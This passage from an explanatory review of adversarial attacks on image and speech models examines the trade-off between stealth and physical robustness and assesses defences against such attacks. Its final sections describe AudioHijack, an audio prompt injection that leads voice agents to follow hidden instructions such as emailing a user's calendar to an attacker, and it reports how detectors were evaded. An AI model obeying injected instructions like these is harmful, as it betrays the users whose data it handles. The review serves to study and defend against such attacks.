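The inequality allows a gap of zero, and the size of the gap depends on the channel. In the 1,000-pixel example, the attacker needed a change of 1.5 steps out of 255 without distortion, about 2.3 steps to withstand random noise 98% of the time, and 31 steps to withstand blur. If people start to notice changes at 5 steps, only the blur creates a conflict that matters to the attacker, because the change needed to withstand the noise is still too small to see.

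This argument need not apply to an attacker who only has to fool the model through one known channel, because the perturbation no longer has to work as a file. If the camera always shifts the picture by one pixel, the attacker can reverse the alternating pattern, and 1.5 steps are enough again. If the camera's software also sharpens the picture, making fine detail 1.5 times as strong, 1 step is enough, so the attack is fainter than the faintest one that works on the undistorted file.

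Some physical attacks rely on a known channel and are reliable only while that channel stays the same. The perturbations in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* were computed through a particular printer and camera, and they worked in print but performed poorly as digital files. The projector attack by Huang and Ling also learned a single scene, then searched entirely in software and could handle several classifiers and target labels at once.

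### Why experiments can show the opposite

A search that finds a working perturbation rarely finds the least noticeable one. Suppose the faintest perturbation that works as a file has a strength of 10, and the faintest that also works when played in a room has a strength of 12. If a short search for the file-only perturbation ends 50% above its minimum, and a thorough search for the one that survives the room ends 10% above its minimum, the results are 15 and 13.2. The surviving perturbation then looks stealthier, even though its minimum strength is higher.

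Unequal effort of this kind probably explains why a masking penalty seemed to help Protopopov's attack. The same problem affects *DynamicPAE* (2024), which presents a fast generator of adversarial patterns for changing scenes. Its method beat a standard iterative attack, but the paper acknowledges that the standard attack might do better on the same image with enough iterations, though this would take unacceptably long.

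Two searches of equal length can still reach different solutions. A gradient only shows which small change helps next, so a search can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. An extra penalty or a random distortion may push the search away from the poor solution, which could be why a mild smoothness penalty strengthened Woo and Lee's patches. Such results don't contradict the inequality, because they show that the first search missed a better solution.

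### Robust and non-robust features

The inequality also doesn't explain why the gap is often large. One influential explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to have a mean of zero, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

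E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change that an attacker may make:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where the minimum runs over all permitted perturbations δ.

For example, photographs of cats might contain a fine texture that is one brightness step stronger than in photographs of dogs. An attacker who may change each pixel by two steps can reverse this difference, so the texture is useful for classification but not robust. Changing the shape of the ears would require much larger pixel changes. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both texture and ear shape.

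Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They perturbed each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, nearly all of the pictures looked mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The faint perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart in ordinary pictures.

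In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model, meaning one trained on perturbed examples. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. The researchers think non-robust features also explain why an attack made for one model can fool another, because separately trained models are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

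Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* that ordinary perturbations often don't survive because they manipulate non-robust features, which real conditions disrupt. Robust features survive better, but people can see them. If they are right, an attacker has to choose between stealth and survival.

This is plausible for fine textures, but the definition doesn't quite support it. "Robust" here means able to withstand the worst change an attacker could choose, but printing errors aren't chosen to defeat the feature. A faint, even tint could be non-robust because an equally faint opposite tint would cancel it, yet blur would leave it unchanged. Conversely, a feature that withstands every change of up to 8 steps may fail in print, where errors can be much larger. Some perturbations may therefore be both faint and durable, depending on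 how the channel distorts them.

Researchers also disagree about how neatly features divide into robust and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some that exploit no useful feature. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are small patterns entangled with robust ones, so apparently meaningless noise may be a fragment of something a person would recognise.

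Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave small models 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to store in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made the models drop all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones. But the settings almost guaranteed this result, because the attacks used in training were about five times as large as the maximum value of a weak feature.

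### An attack built from robust features

Wang and colleagues tried to use robust features without making them obvious. Their method first finds features that several classifiers associate with the target class even after noise is added. It then blends these features into the parts of the original picture that the classifiers rely on most. Finally, it searches for a mask, like the one that defines a patch, that keeps only the changes needed for the attack and restores the original picture elsewhere.

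Penalties favour a small, smooth mask and a result similar to the original. A transparency setting can make the change fainter still.

They printed 100 of the altered pictures at 10 by 10 centimetres and photographed them with a phone from 10 centimetres away. The attack produced its target label in 87%, 92% and 71% of cases on the three classifiers used in the search, compared with at least 99% for the digital files. The rate averaged 44% across nine other classifiers. Printing also reduced one classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 60%.

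The next table shows how success changed with the camera's angle. In each pair, the first figure is the average for the classifiers used in the search and the second is the average for the others. The structural similarity scores (1 means identical) are for the files, not the photographs.

| Attack | 15° | 30° | 45° | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 79% / 39% | 73% / 35% | 56% / 22% | 0.89 |
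| Reflected light | 41% / 13% | 27% / 6% | 19% / 3% | 0.84 |
| CleanSheet (perturbation) | 42% / 18% | 36% / 13% | 31% / 9% | 0.77 |
| Texture patch | 41% / 8% | 35% / 6% | 32% / 5% | 0.68 |
| Copy/paste patch | 41% / 13% | 35% / 11% | 30% / 8% | 0.56 |

The robust-feature attack did best in every column, so the older attacks had not reached the limit of what is possible. But it did not eliminate the trade-off. Wang and colleagues added the mask because robust features are visible, and the attack still lost nearly a third of its success on the known classifiers between 15 and 45 degrees.

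The similarity score is also weak evidence of stealth, because the garish square patch in *The Outline of Deception* scored higher than any attack in this table, although it was tested on different pictures.

### Why decibels and similarity scores mislead

The signal-to-noise ratio counts even the noise that the original audio hides, so Ettenhofer and colleagues' masked attack scored as much noisier than their baseline, although more listeners called the masked recordings clean.

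Image scores can also produce the wrong ranking, as the garish square suggests. Most of them need an exact original for comparison, which is hard to obtain outdoors because light and background keep changing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, compared such scores with human judgement. They used a driving simulator to make 2,688 pictures of cars, some plain, some with ordinary painted designs, and some with one of five adversarial patterns. Each of the 126 participants viewed a share of the pictures for 2.5 seconds each and rated how natural they looked from 1 to 5. Plain cars averaged 3.93. The best of the five attacks averaged 2.77, even though several had been presented as natural-looking.

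Li and colleagues then used rank correlation to measure how closely the pictures' ranking by computed score matched people's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Simulated cars | Photographs of a toy car |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | −0.27 |

LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to two pictures, and many researchers treat it as a good stand-in for human vision. Here its relation to human ratings was weak and changed direction between the two sets. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial patterns may distort the responses of the networks that such scores rely on.

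Changes in viewing distance, angle or light also improved a pattern's rating by up to 35%. One attack looked more natural than another overall but less natural from 10 metres away, so a researcher could unintentionally pick a flattering photograph. Of the 48 physical attacks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 20 came with claims of naturalness or stealth, but 11 of those 20 had no experiment to support the claim.

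The benchmark also has faults. According to its *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness*, participants rated whether a picture was "natural and beautiful", so an ugly but ordinary paint job could score badly. Their ratings also agreed only loosely. On a standard measure where 1 means all raters agree, agreement was 0.22 at first and 0.34 after the team removed unreliable ratings.

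### What to ask the people who listen or look

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey of attacks on cameras, predicts that human studies will remain crucial even though they are subjective, because computed scores miss part of what people perceive. It describes a common design that tests imperceptibility in the strict sense by showing participants the original and altered pictures together.

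In a single-sample test, each person hears or sees one version and says whether anything seems wrong. This is closer to how a passenger hears a song on the radio. People usually notice more in a paired test, as they did with Qin and colleagues' masked recordings.

Researchers can also prime participants by telling them that some samples contain an attack, perhaps with examples. Primed participants resemble a security guard or an engineer inspecting a suspicious sign. Their answers are weak evidence of whether pedestrians, who have no reason to look, would notice the attack. A result such as "30% noticed" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports what the participants knew.

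Every design needs unaltered samples, because people report faults that aren't there. If H is the share of altered samples that people call altered and F the share of unaltered samples that they call altered, psychologists often calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the samples apart. If 60% of people report noise in an attack and 50% report it in clean audio, d′ is only 0.25. If the figures are 30% and 2%, it is 1.5, so the second attack is much easier to detect even though fewer people reported it. By this measure, Qin and colleagues' masked attack scores about 0.1 and their combined attack about 2.5.

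A result "no better than guessing" may also mean that the test was too small. Suppose 65% of people could pick out the altered recording from a pair. In a test with 20 listeners who each judge one pair, at least 15 must be right for the result to be statistically significant. About three in four such tests would fall short of that and miss an audible perturbation.

### How selection and simulation flatter an attack

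If each of 20 recordings has a 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The best recording's result is a reasonable measure of danger if the attacker can test recordings in private, but it is misleading when a paper reports it as the method's success rate.

Chance alone can also make a mediocre recording look excellent. If each of Yakura and Sakuma's 500 versions of a perturbation worked half the time, there would be a 39% chance that at least one succeeded in all ten plays. To find the best version's true success rate, researchers have to play it again and count only the new plays. The same applies when they pick the best stretch of a video.

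Simulated channels also overstate an attack's success because the attacker designs the perturbation with the same simulator used to test it, so the test omits any distortion the simulator's designers forgot. Ettenhofer and colleagues' robust attack, for example, did far worse in a real office than in simulated rooms. Simulation is still useful for comparing two attacks under identical conditions, although the one that does better may simply fit the simulator more closely.

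### One score for everything

The first version of *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, from 2022, called the problem a "trilemma" between effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness. A survey of existing attacks can show that none has yet achieved all three, but it cannot establish the impossibility that the word "trilemma" suggests.

The 2024 version of *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* instead scores attacks on six criteria and adds them up:

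score = 0.3 · effectiveness + 0.2 · robustness + 0.2 · stealthiness + 0.1 · (aesthetics + practicability + economics).

Effectiveness is the proportion of the model's accuracy that the attack removes. Thirty participants rated stealthiness, aesthetics and practicability from 1 to 5 after a briefing on physical attacks, which primed their judgements. The survey estimates economics from the cost of materials.

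The robustness score is the number of factors, out of six, that an attack's designers considered: other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation. The score for distance is therefore the same whether an attack works at 20 metres or weakens after two.

The sum also hides the trade-off it was meant to capture. A garish pattern with perfect effectiveness and the lowest stealth rating (0.2) gets 0.34 from these two criteria. A discreet pattern that often fails, with an effectiveness of 0.6 and a stealth rating of 0.8, gets the same score. The survey acknowledges that fixed weights cannot suit every situation and that its accuracy figures come from papers with different experiments.

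### Curves instead of single points

Researchers usually compare attacks on success and image quality after giving each the same limit ε, often 16 out of 255. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a better method in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. They varied ε from 2 to 32 and plotted success against image quality, producing a curve for each attack.

Dai and colleagues studied how well adversarial digital images transfer between models. With the perturbation limit ε fixed at 16, PGD, a standard iterative attack, looked cleaner than stronger attacks on most scores, but its success rate averaged only 32% across models, including the one used to compute the perturbations. The stronger attacks reached 32% with a much smaller ε, and at that setting they looked better than PGD. Dai and colleagues conclude that the apparent conflict between transfer and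 stealth is an artefact of comparing attacks at a fixed limit.

They are right that a stronger attack does not have to look worse than a weaker one. But raising any one attack's success rate still requires more distortion, so each attack's curve still shows a trade-off. Their point does not affect the subset argument, which concerns the best possible perturbations rather than the ones a particular method finds.

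The curves show how much the distortion depends on the attack method. At about 63% success, LPIPS ranged from 0.042 for the best attack to 0.320 for the worst, where lower means closer to the original. The best attack used the team's new technique, which penalises the largest change to any pixel. In most cases some pixels still changed by the maximum allowed, but probably fewer did. A researcher who had tested only the worst attack would have greatly overestimated the distortion needed for that success rate.

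Dai and colleagues used nine measures of image quality because no single one is reliable, and their results support this. At ε = 16, the strongest attack, OPS, had almost twice PGD's LPIPS (0.293 against 0.155), which suggests that it was much more visible. But OPS scored as more natural than PGD on NIQE, which is calculated without the original image (6.75 against 8.29, where lower is better). They used no human judges, and they leave open whether their improvement would survive printing and photography.

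### What a sound experiment would look like

The same kind of curve would suit physical attacks, with human detection in place of computed scores. A fair test of stealth against survival could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the originals, the target outputs and a real channel in advance, and check how well the model handles the unaltered originals through that channel.
2. Give every attack the same computing time, the same number of random starting points and the same knowledge of the channel.
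3. At each of several strengths, play or print every result, including the unpromising ones. If the attacker may select the best, test the selected ones again.
4. Let people who don't know which samples are altered judge them in the same room or street, mixed with unaltered ones.
5. Plot the success rate against d′ or a similar measure of detection.

To estimate how much stealth an attack loses by having to survive the physical channel, researchers could plot detection against success rate, with one curve for attacks designed for and tested on files and another for attacks designed for and tested through the channel. The difference in detection at the same success rate, say 50%, is the loss for those methods. The unavoidable loss may be larger or smaller, because both searches may have missed fainter perturbations. Longer searches would show how stable the estimate is.

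Li and colleagues came close to this design for one attack on car detection. They plotted success against human ratings for seven versions of a pattern at different settings, but with only 11 raters. They ran no statistical test at matched success rates because tuning different attacks to exactly the same rate would have taken too much computing. With enough points on the curve, researchers can estimate the values between two tested strengths instead of tuning each attack exactly.

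## How far can defenders rely on the trade-off?

Defenders can deliberately distort a perturbation, as a room does by accident. Software between the microphone and the model can remove the parts of a signal that people don't perceive, so that an attack has to use the parts they do. Defenders can also use software to look for the attack, because a perturbation strong enough to survive may be strong enough to detect. Both methods have worked well in tests, but usually less well when the attacker knows about them.

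### Deleting what people cannot hear

Masking lets attackers hide a perturbation under louder sounds. *Dompteur*, by Eisenhofer's team, uses the same effect in a defence that aims to make adversarial examples audible rather than prevent them.

Their filter calculates the masking threshold H(n, k) for each moment n and frequency k of a recording. It then compares this threshold with the level S(n, k) of the sound and passes on

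T(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and S(n, k) otherwise.

With the margin Φ at zero, the filter deletes only what people cannot hear. If a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz masks everything below 42 dB at 1,080 Hz, the filter deletes sound at 1,080 Hz only below 42 dB. With Φ at 12 dB, it deletes everything at 1,080 Hz up to 54 dB, including sounds between 42 and 54 dB that people can hear. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which matter little for understanding speech.

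The team retrained the speech recogniser Kaldi on filtered speech. Its word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 5.90% to 6.10% with Φ at zero, and to 7.83%, about a third more errors, with Φ at 14 dB. Without retraining, Kaldi's error rate on filtered speech was 8.74%, apparently because it had learned from ordinary training to rely partly on sounds that people cannot hear.

The team then attacked the defended recogniser with full knowledge of both filters. They tried to make it transcribe each of 50 short speech recordings as "send secret financial report". The table shows the quietest successful attack on each recording across four search settings.

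| Recogniser and attack | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, no masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

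The paper's headline figure is the 24.33 dB of extra noise that attackers had to add at Φ = 12, compared with the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, but only two recordings worked at that setting. The result at Φ = 6 is based on 46 recordings and shows a gap of 13.4 dB, which means the perturbation had nearly five times the amplitude relative to the speech.

With the margin Φ set to zero, every attack still worked, and the perturbations were only 2.4 dB stronger than unmasked ones against ordinary Kaldi. When the team used music instead of speech, the perturbations were 3.1 dB weaker. Measuring in decibels understates the benefit, since the attacker no longer gains anything from the part of a perturbation below the masking threshold. Even so, most of the extra noise came from raising the margin, which makes the recogniser ignore some sounds that its users can hear.

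The failures at high margins are weaker evidence than they seem, because a better search might find more attacks. When the filter deletes a component, the gradient for that component is zero, which gives the search no indication that a louder version might help. At Φ = 12, the search found no attacks with the two smallest step sizes and one attack with each of the two largest. The team accepts that other recordings might work even at Φ = 14.

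In a listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of altered speech, music and birdsong alongside the originals. They could clearly tell the attacks on the filtered recogniser from both the originals and masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi. Because listeners had the originals for comparison, the test does not show how many people would notice an attack without them. But the team had picked the cleanest examples they could find for Φ = 12, which should have made the attacks harder to spot.

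All these attacks reached the recogniser as files. The filter can therefore make an attack audible even when no loudspeaker or room does.

### Running the recogniser twice

*WaveGuard* (2021) describes a detector that works without changing the recogniser. It transcribes each recording as it arrives and again after deliberately distorting it, then raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. Ordinary speech produces similar transcripts both times, but the distortion usually stops a delicate perturbation from working.

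The detector correctly classified about 95% to 100% of recordings in tests against targeted attacks that were not designed to evade it, depending on the attack and the distortion. These included the attack that Qin and colleagues had designed for simulated rooms, since its robustness to echoes did not make it robust to these distortions. Accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, for an untargeted attack, whose transcripts were already closer to the original.

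An attacker who knows about the detector has to produce the target phrase both with and without the distortion, so the subset argument applies exactly. How much louder the perturbation has to be depends on the distortion. The table gives the perturbation's peak level relative to the speech.

| Distortion | Perturbation | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | no detector |
| Weakening high and low frequencies | −44.1 dB | 50% |
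| Storing each sample less precisely | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Lowering the sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| Rebuilding speech from a vocal-tract model | −29.4 dB | 86% |
| The same, with a stronger attack | −16.7 dB | 50% |
| Rebuilding speech from a coarse spectrum | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| The same, with a stronger attack | −15.1 dB | 50% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Attackers needed hardly any extra volume to defeat the detector that weakened high and low frequencies. The two rebuilding methods were much harder to beat because they reduce speech to a compact description and generate a new recording from it, so a perturbation survives only if it changes the description. The attacks that did this reached about 15% to 18% of the speech's peak amplitude, making them more than 25 times as strong as attacks on the unprotected recogniser.

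The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* changes such a description directly, so the altered audio contains little of the noise that these defences remove. In one test, Liao and colleagues used *WaveGuard*'s method to clean recordings before Whisper transcribed them. Cleaning cut the word error rate from 61% to 15% for a standard iterative attack, but only from 75% to 57% for the feature attack. The search did not account for the defence.

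Volunteers had judged most of these recordings indistinguishable from the originals, so a perturbation can survive such cleaning without sounding like noise, at least when the attacker only wants to spoil the transcript.

### Finding a patch

The strong colours that help a patch survive printing also give software a way to find it. Some programs search for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Others search for areas that trigger unusually strong responses in the network or that differ from natural pictures. The programs then smooth or cover the suspicious area before the object detector runs.

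*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 patches and 11 object detectors. Patches meant to hide people lowered the detectors' average precision to 31 out of 100. The best defence, NutNet, restored it to 77. Another, PAD, did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a car.

Natural-looking patches were harder to find. The next table shows average precision with three of the defences (higher is better for the defender). GNAP is the patch Hu and colleagues made with an image generator.

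| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (undisguised) | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA (undisguised) | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

SAC made no real difference to the natural-looking patches. But even without a defense, those patches did much less damage than the undisguised ones, which still did more harm when SAC or NutNet was running. Disguising a patch from software therefore weakens it, much as disguising it from people does.

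Retraining may also make disguised patches easier to detect. After Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on a wider range of patches, its detection score rose from 71 to 86 against DM-NAP and from 52 to 73 against a type of patch not in the training set.

Attackers who know the defence can often get past it. For example, a smoother patch defeats a program that looks for sharp differences between pixels. Two other programs were harder to evade because they look for strong network responses or for high visual complexity, and patches without these properties were less effective as attacks. PAD was also hard to evade, but Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the defence itself, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. That is less reassuring, because attackers can sometimes substitute approximate gradients, as *WaveGuard* did when testing its own detector.

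Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of printed patch. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. PAD often misidentified people as patches in these pictures, so it removed the people the detector was supposed to find.

### Traces of playback

Defenders can also look for signs that speech came from a loudspeaker. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* studies attacks on speaker verification, which some banks use to check a caller's identity by voice. Wang's team played adversarial recordings through three loudspeakers and re-recorded them on three phones.

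Playback affected the targeted systems very differently. When the attacker had full access to the system, playback cut the attack's success rate against RawNet from 100% to 33.5%, but the rate against ECAPA stayed at 100%. RawNet works directly on the sound wave, whereas ECAPA uses a coarser description of the spectrum that playback probably disturbs less.

To help attacks survive replay, the team built a neural simulator, trained on pairs of clean and replayed recordings to predict how a particular loudspeaker and phone would change a new recording. The attack starts from a simulated replay of clean speech, and after each step the attacker uses the simulator to check whether the result would still work. This doubled the success rate against RawNet to 66.9%. Against ECAPA, when the attacker had access only to other systems, it raised the rate from 57.8% to 75.8%. The team limited the perturbation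 to 1% of full scale but did not test whether people could hear it.

One detector is trained only on genuine speech and flags anything that differs too much from it. When it was tuned to make false alarms and missed attacks about equally common, both rates were roughly 11%. The comparable rate was 19.8% for an earlier method, which cleans the recording and checks whether the verification score changes.

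The false alarm rate was 2.6% for audiobooks but 19.9% for speech from YouTube, which is noisier. At these rates, somebody who speaks to a device 40 times a day would get about one false alarm a day with audiobook-quality speech and about eight with YouTube-quality speech.

The detector may partly be recognising loudspeakers instead of perturbations, because about 93% of the attack recordings in the collection had been through the team's playback equipment and none of the genuine speech had. A bank might not mind, since its customers should be speaking live, but a smart speaker often picks up harmless speech from a television, which the detector might flag as an attack. The team also did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

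### Audio that arrives as a file

People increasingly give AI assistants podcasts, videos and meeting recordings to transcribe or summarise. A perturbation in such a file does not have to survive a loudspeaker or a room, so the attacker does not have to sacrifice stealth for physical robustness.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present AudioHijack, an attack that alters a recording so that an audio-language model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. These models take in sound and text together, and some can also search the web or send emails. The attacker needs a copy of the model or a closely related one, but does not need to know what the user will ask.

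Across 13 models, AudioHijack succeeded on average 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the type of misbehaviour. One model with an unusually small vocabulary of sounds was much more resistant. The attack also partly carried over to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Chen and colleagues sent these agents altered files that had already worked on models running on the researchers' own computers. The attack succeeded 52% to 98% of the time against two agents closely related to those models, and 14% to 65% of the time against a third with a different language model.

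AudioHijack shapes its perturbation like natural reverberation, so the altered recording sounds as if it were made in a more echoing room. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 29 to 30 dB, but this figure leaves out the added reverberation because it compares the altered recording with an already reverberant version of the original. There was no listening test, so the evidence supports calling the perturbation "inconspicuous" better than it supports the title's word, "imperceptible".

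Defences like *Dompteur*, which filter out inaudible sound, can prevent an attack from being inaudible but not from sounding ordinary. Chen and colleagues avoided masking because simple filters can remove masked perturbations. Reverberation is often audible, so a filter that deletes only inaudible sound would probably leave much of it in place, although nobody has tested this.

Distortion-based detection performed poorly. All four distortions that Chen and colleagues borrowed from *WaveGuard* scored below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison is a little unfair to *WaveGuard*. Because assistants give free-form replies, the team compared the model's output probabilities instead of transcripts, and the probabilities may be a less stable signal. The team also left out the coarse-spectrum method, which had been the hardest to defeat without adding a lot of noise.

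Asking the model to check its own reply for signs of manipulation caught only 28% of attacks. A better detector used attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. AudioHijack shifts attention towards the recording and away from the user's request, and the detector looks for this shift. It caught 93% of attacks (recall), and 98% of its alarms were real attacks (precision).

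When the attacker weakened the shift to avoid detection, the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. Precision would be much lower in everyday use, where attacks are rare. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, a precision of 0.90 implies false alarms on about 8% of clean ones. With one attack in every 1,000 recordings, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

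Chen and colleagues did not play any of these recordings through a loudspeaker, and they leave tests on real devices to future work. A perturbation that imitates echoes may not survive real ones, because a room adds its own echoes and the search did not account for them. AudioHijack therefore doesn't show that anyone has overcome the trade-off in a real room.

### When nobody is watching or listening

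Making an attack noticeable protects a system only if someone is there to notice it. Chen and colleagues point out that some AI agents fetch audio from web pages and messages on their own. An attacker could then use a loud perturbation, because nobody will play the file. Someone trying to get an assistant to break its own safety rules doesn't need much stealth either, since the attacker is also the user.

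Automated moderation has a similar weakness. Torp and colleagues consider attackers who want a system to mistake violent audio for something harmless, or a harmless sound for gunfire. After the team reduced their generated recordings to 8,000 samples a second and restored the original rate, about 74% still produced the attacker's chosen label on one of the public models used in the search. A filter for inaudible sound would help little here, because an attacker can work entirely with audible sounds.

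People who notice a perturbation may not recognise it as an attack. Listeners have often blamed the noise on poor equipment, and a passenger who sees a strange pattern on a stop sign may have only a few seconds to react.

Asking the user before doing anything important is a safeguard that works even if nobody hears the attack. In a test of whether AudioHijack could make Mistral's Voxtral-Mini look up a user's calendar and email it to the attacker, the model often asked for confirmation before sending. The attack succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, compared with 83% and 95% on the two other models in that test.
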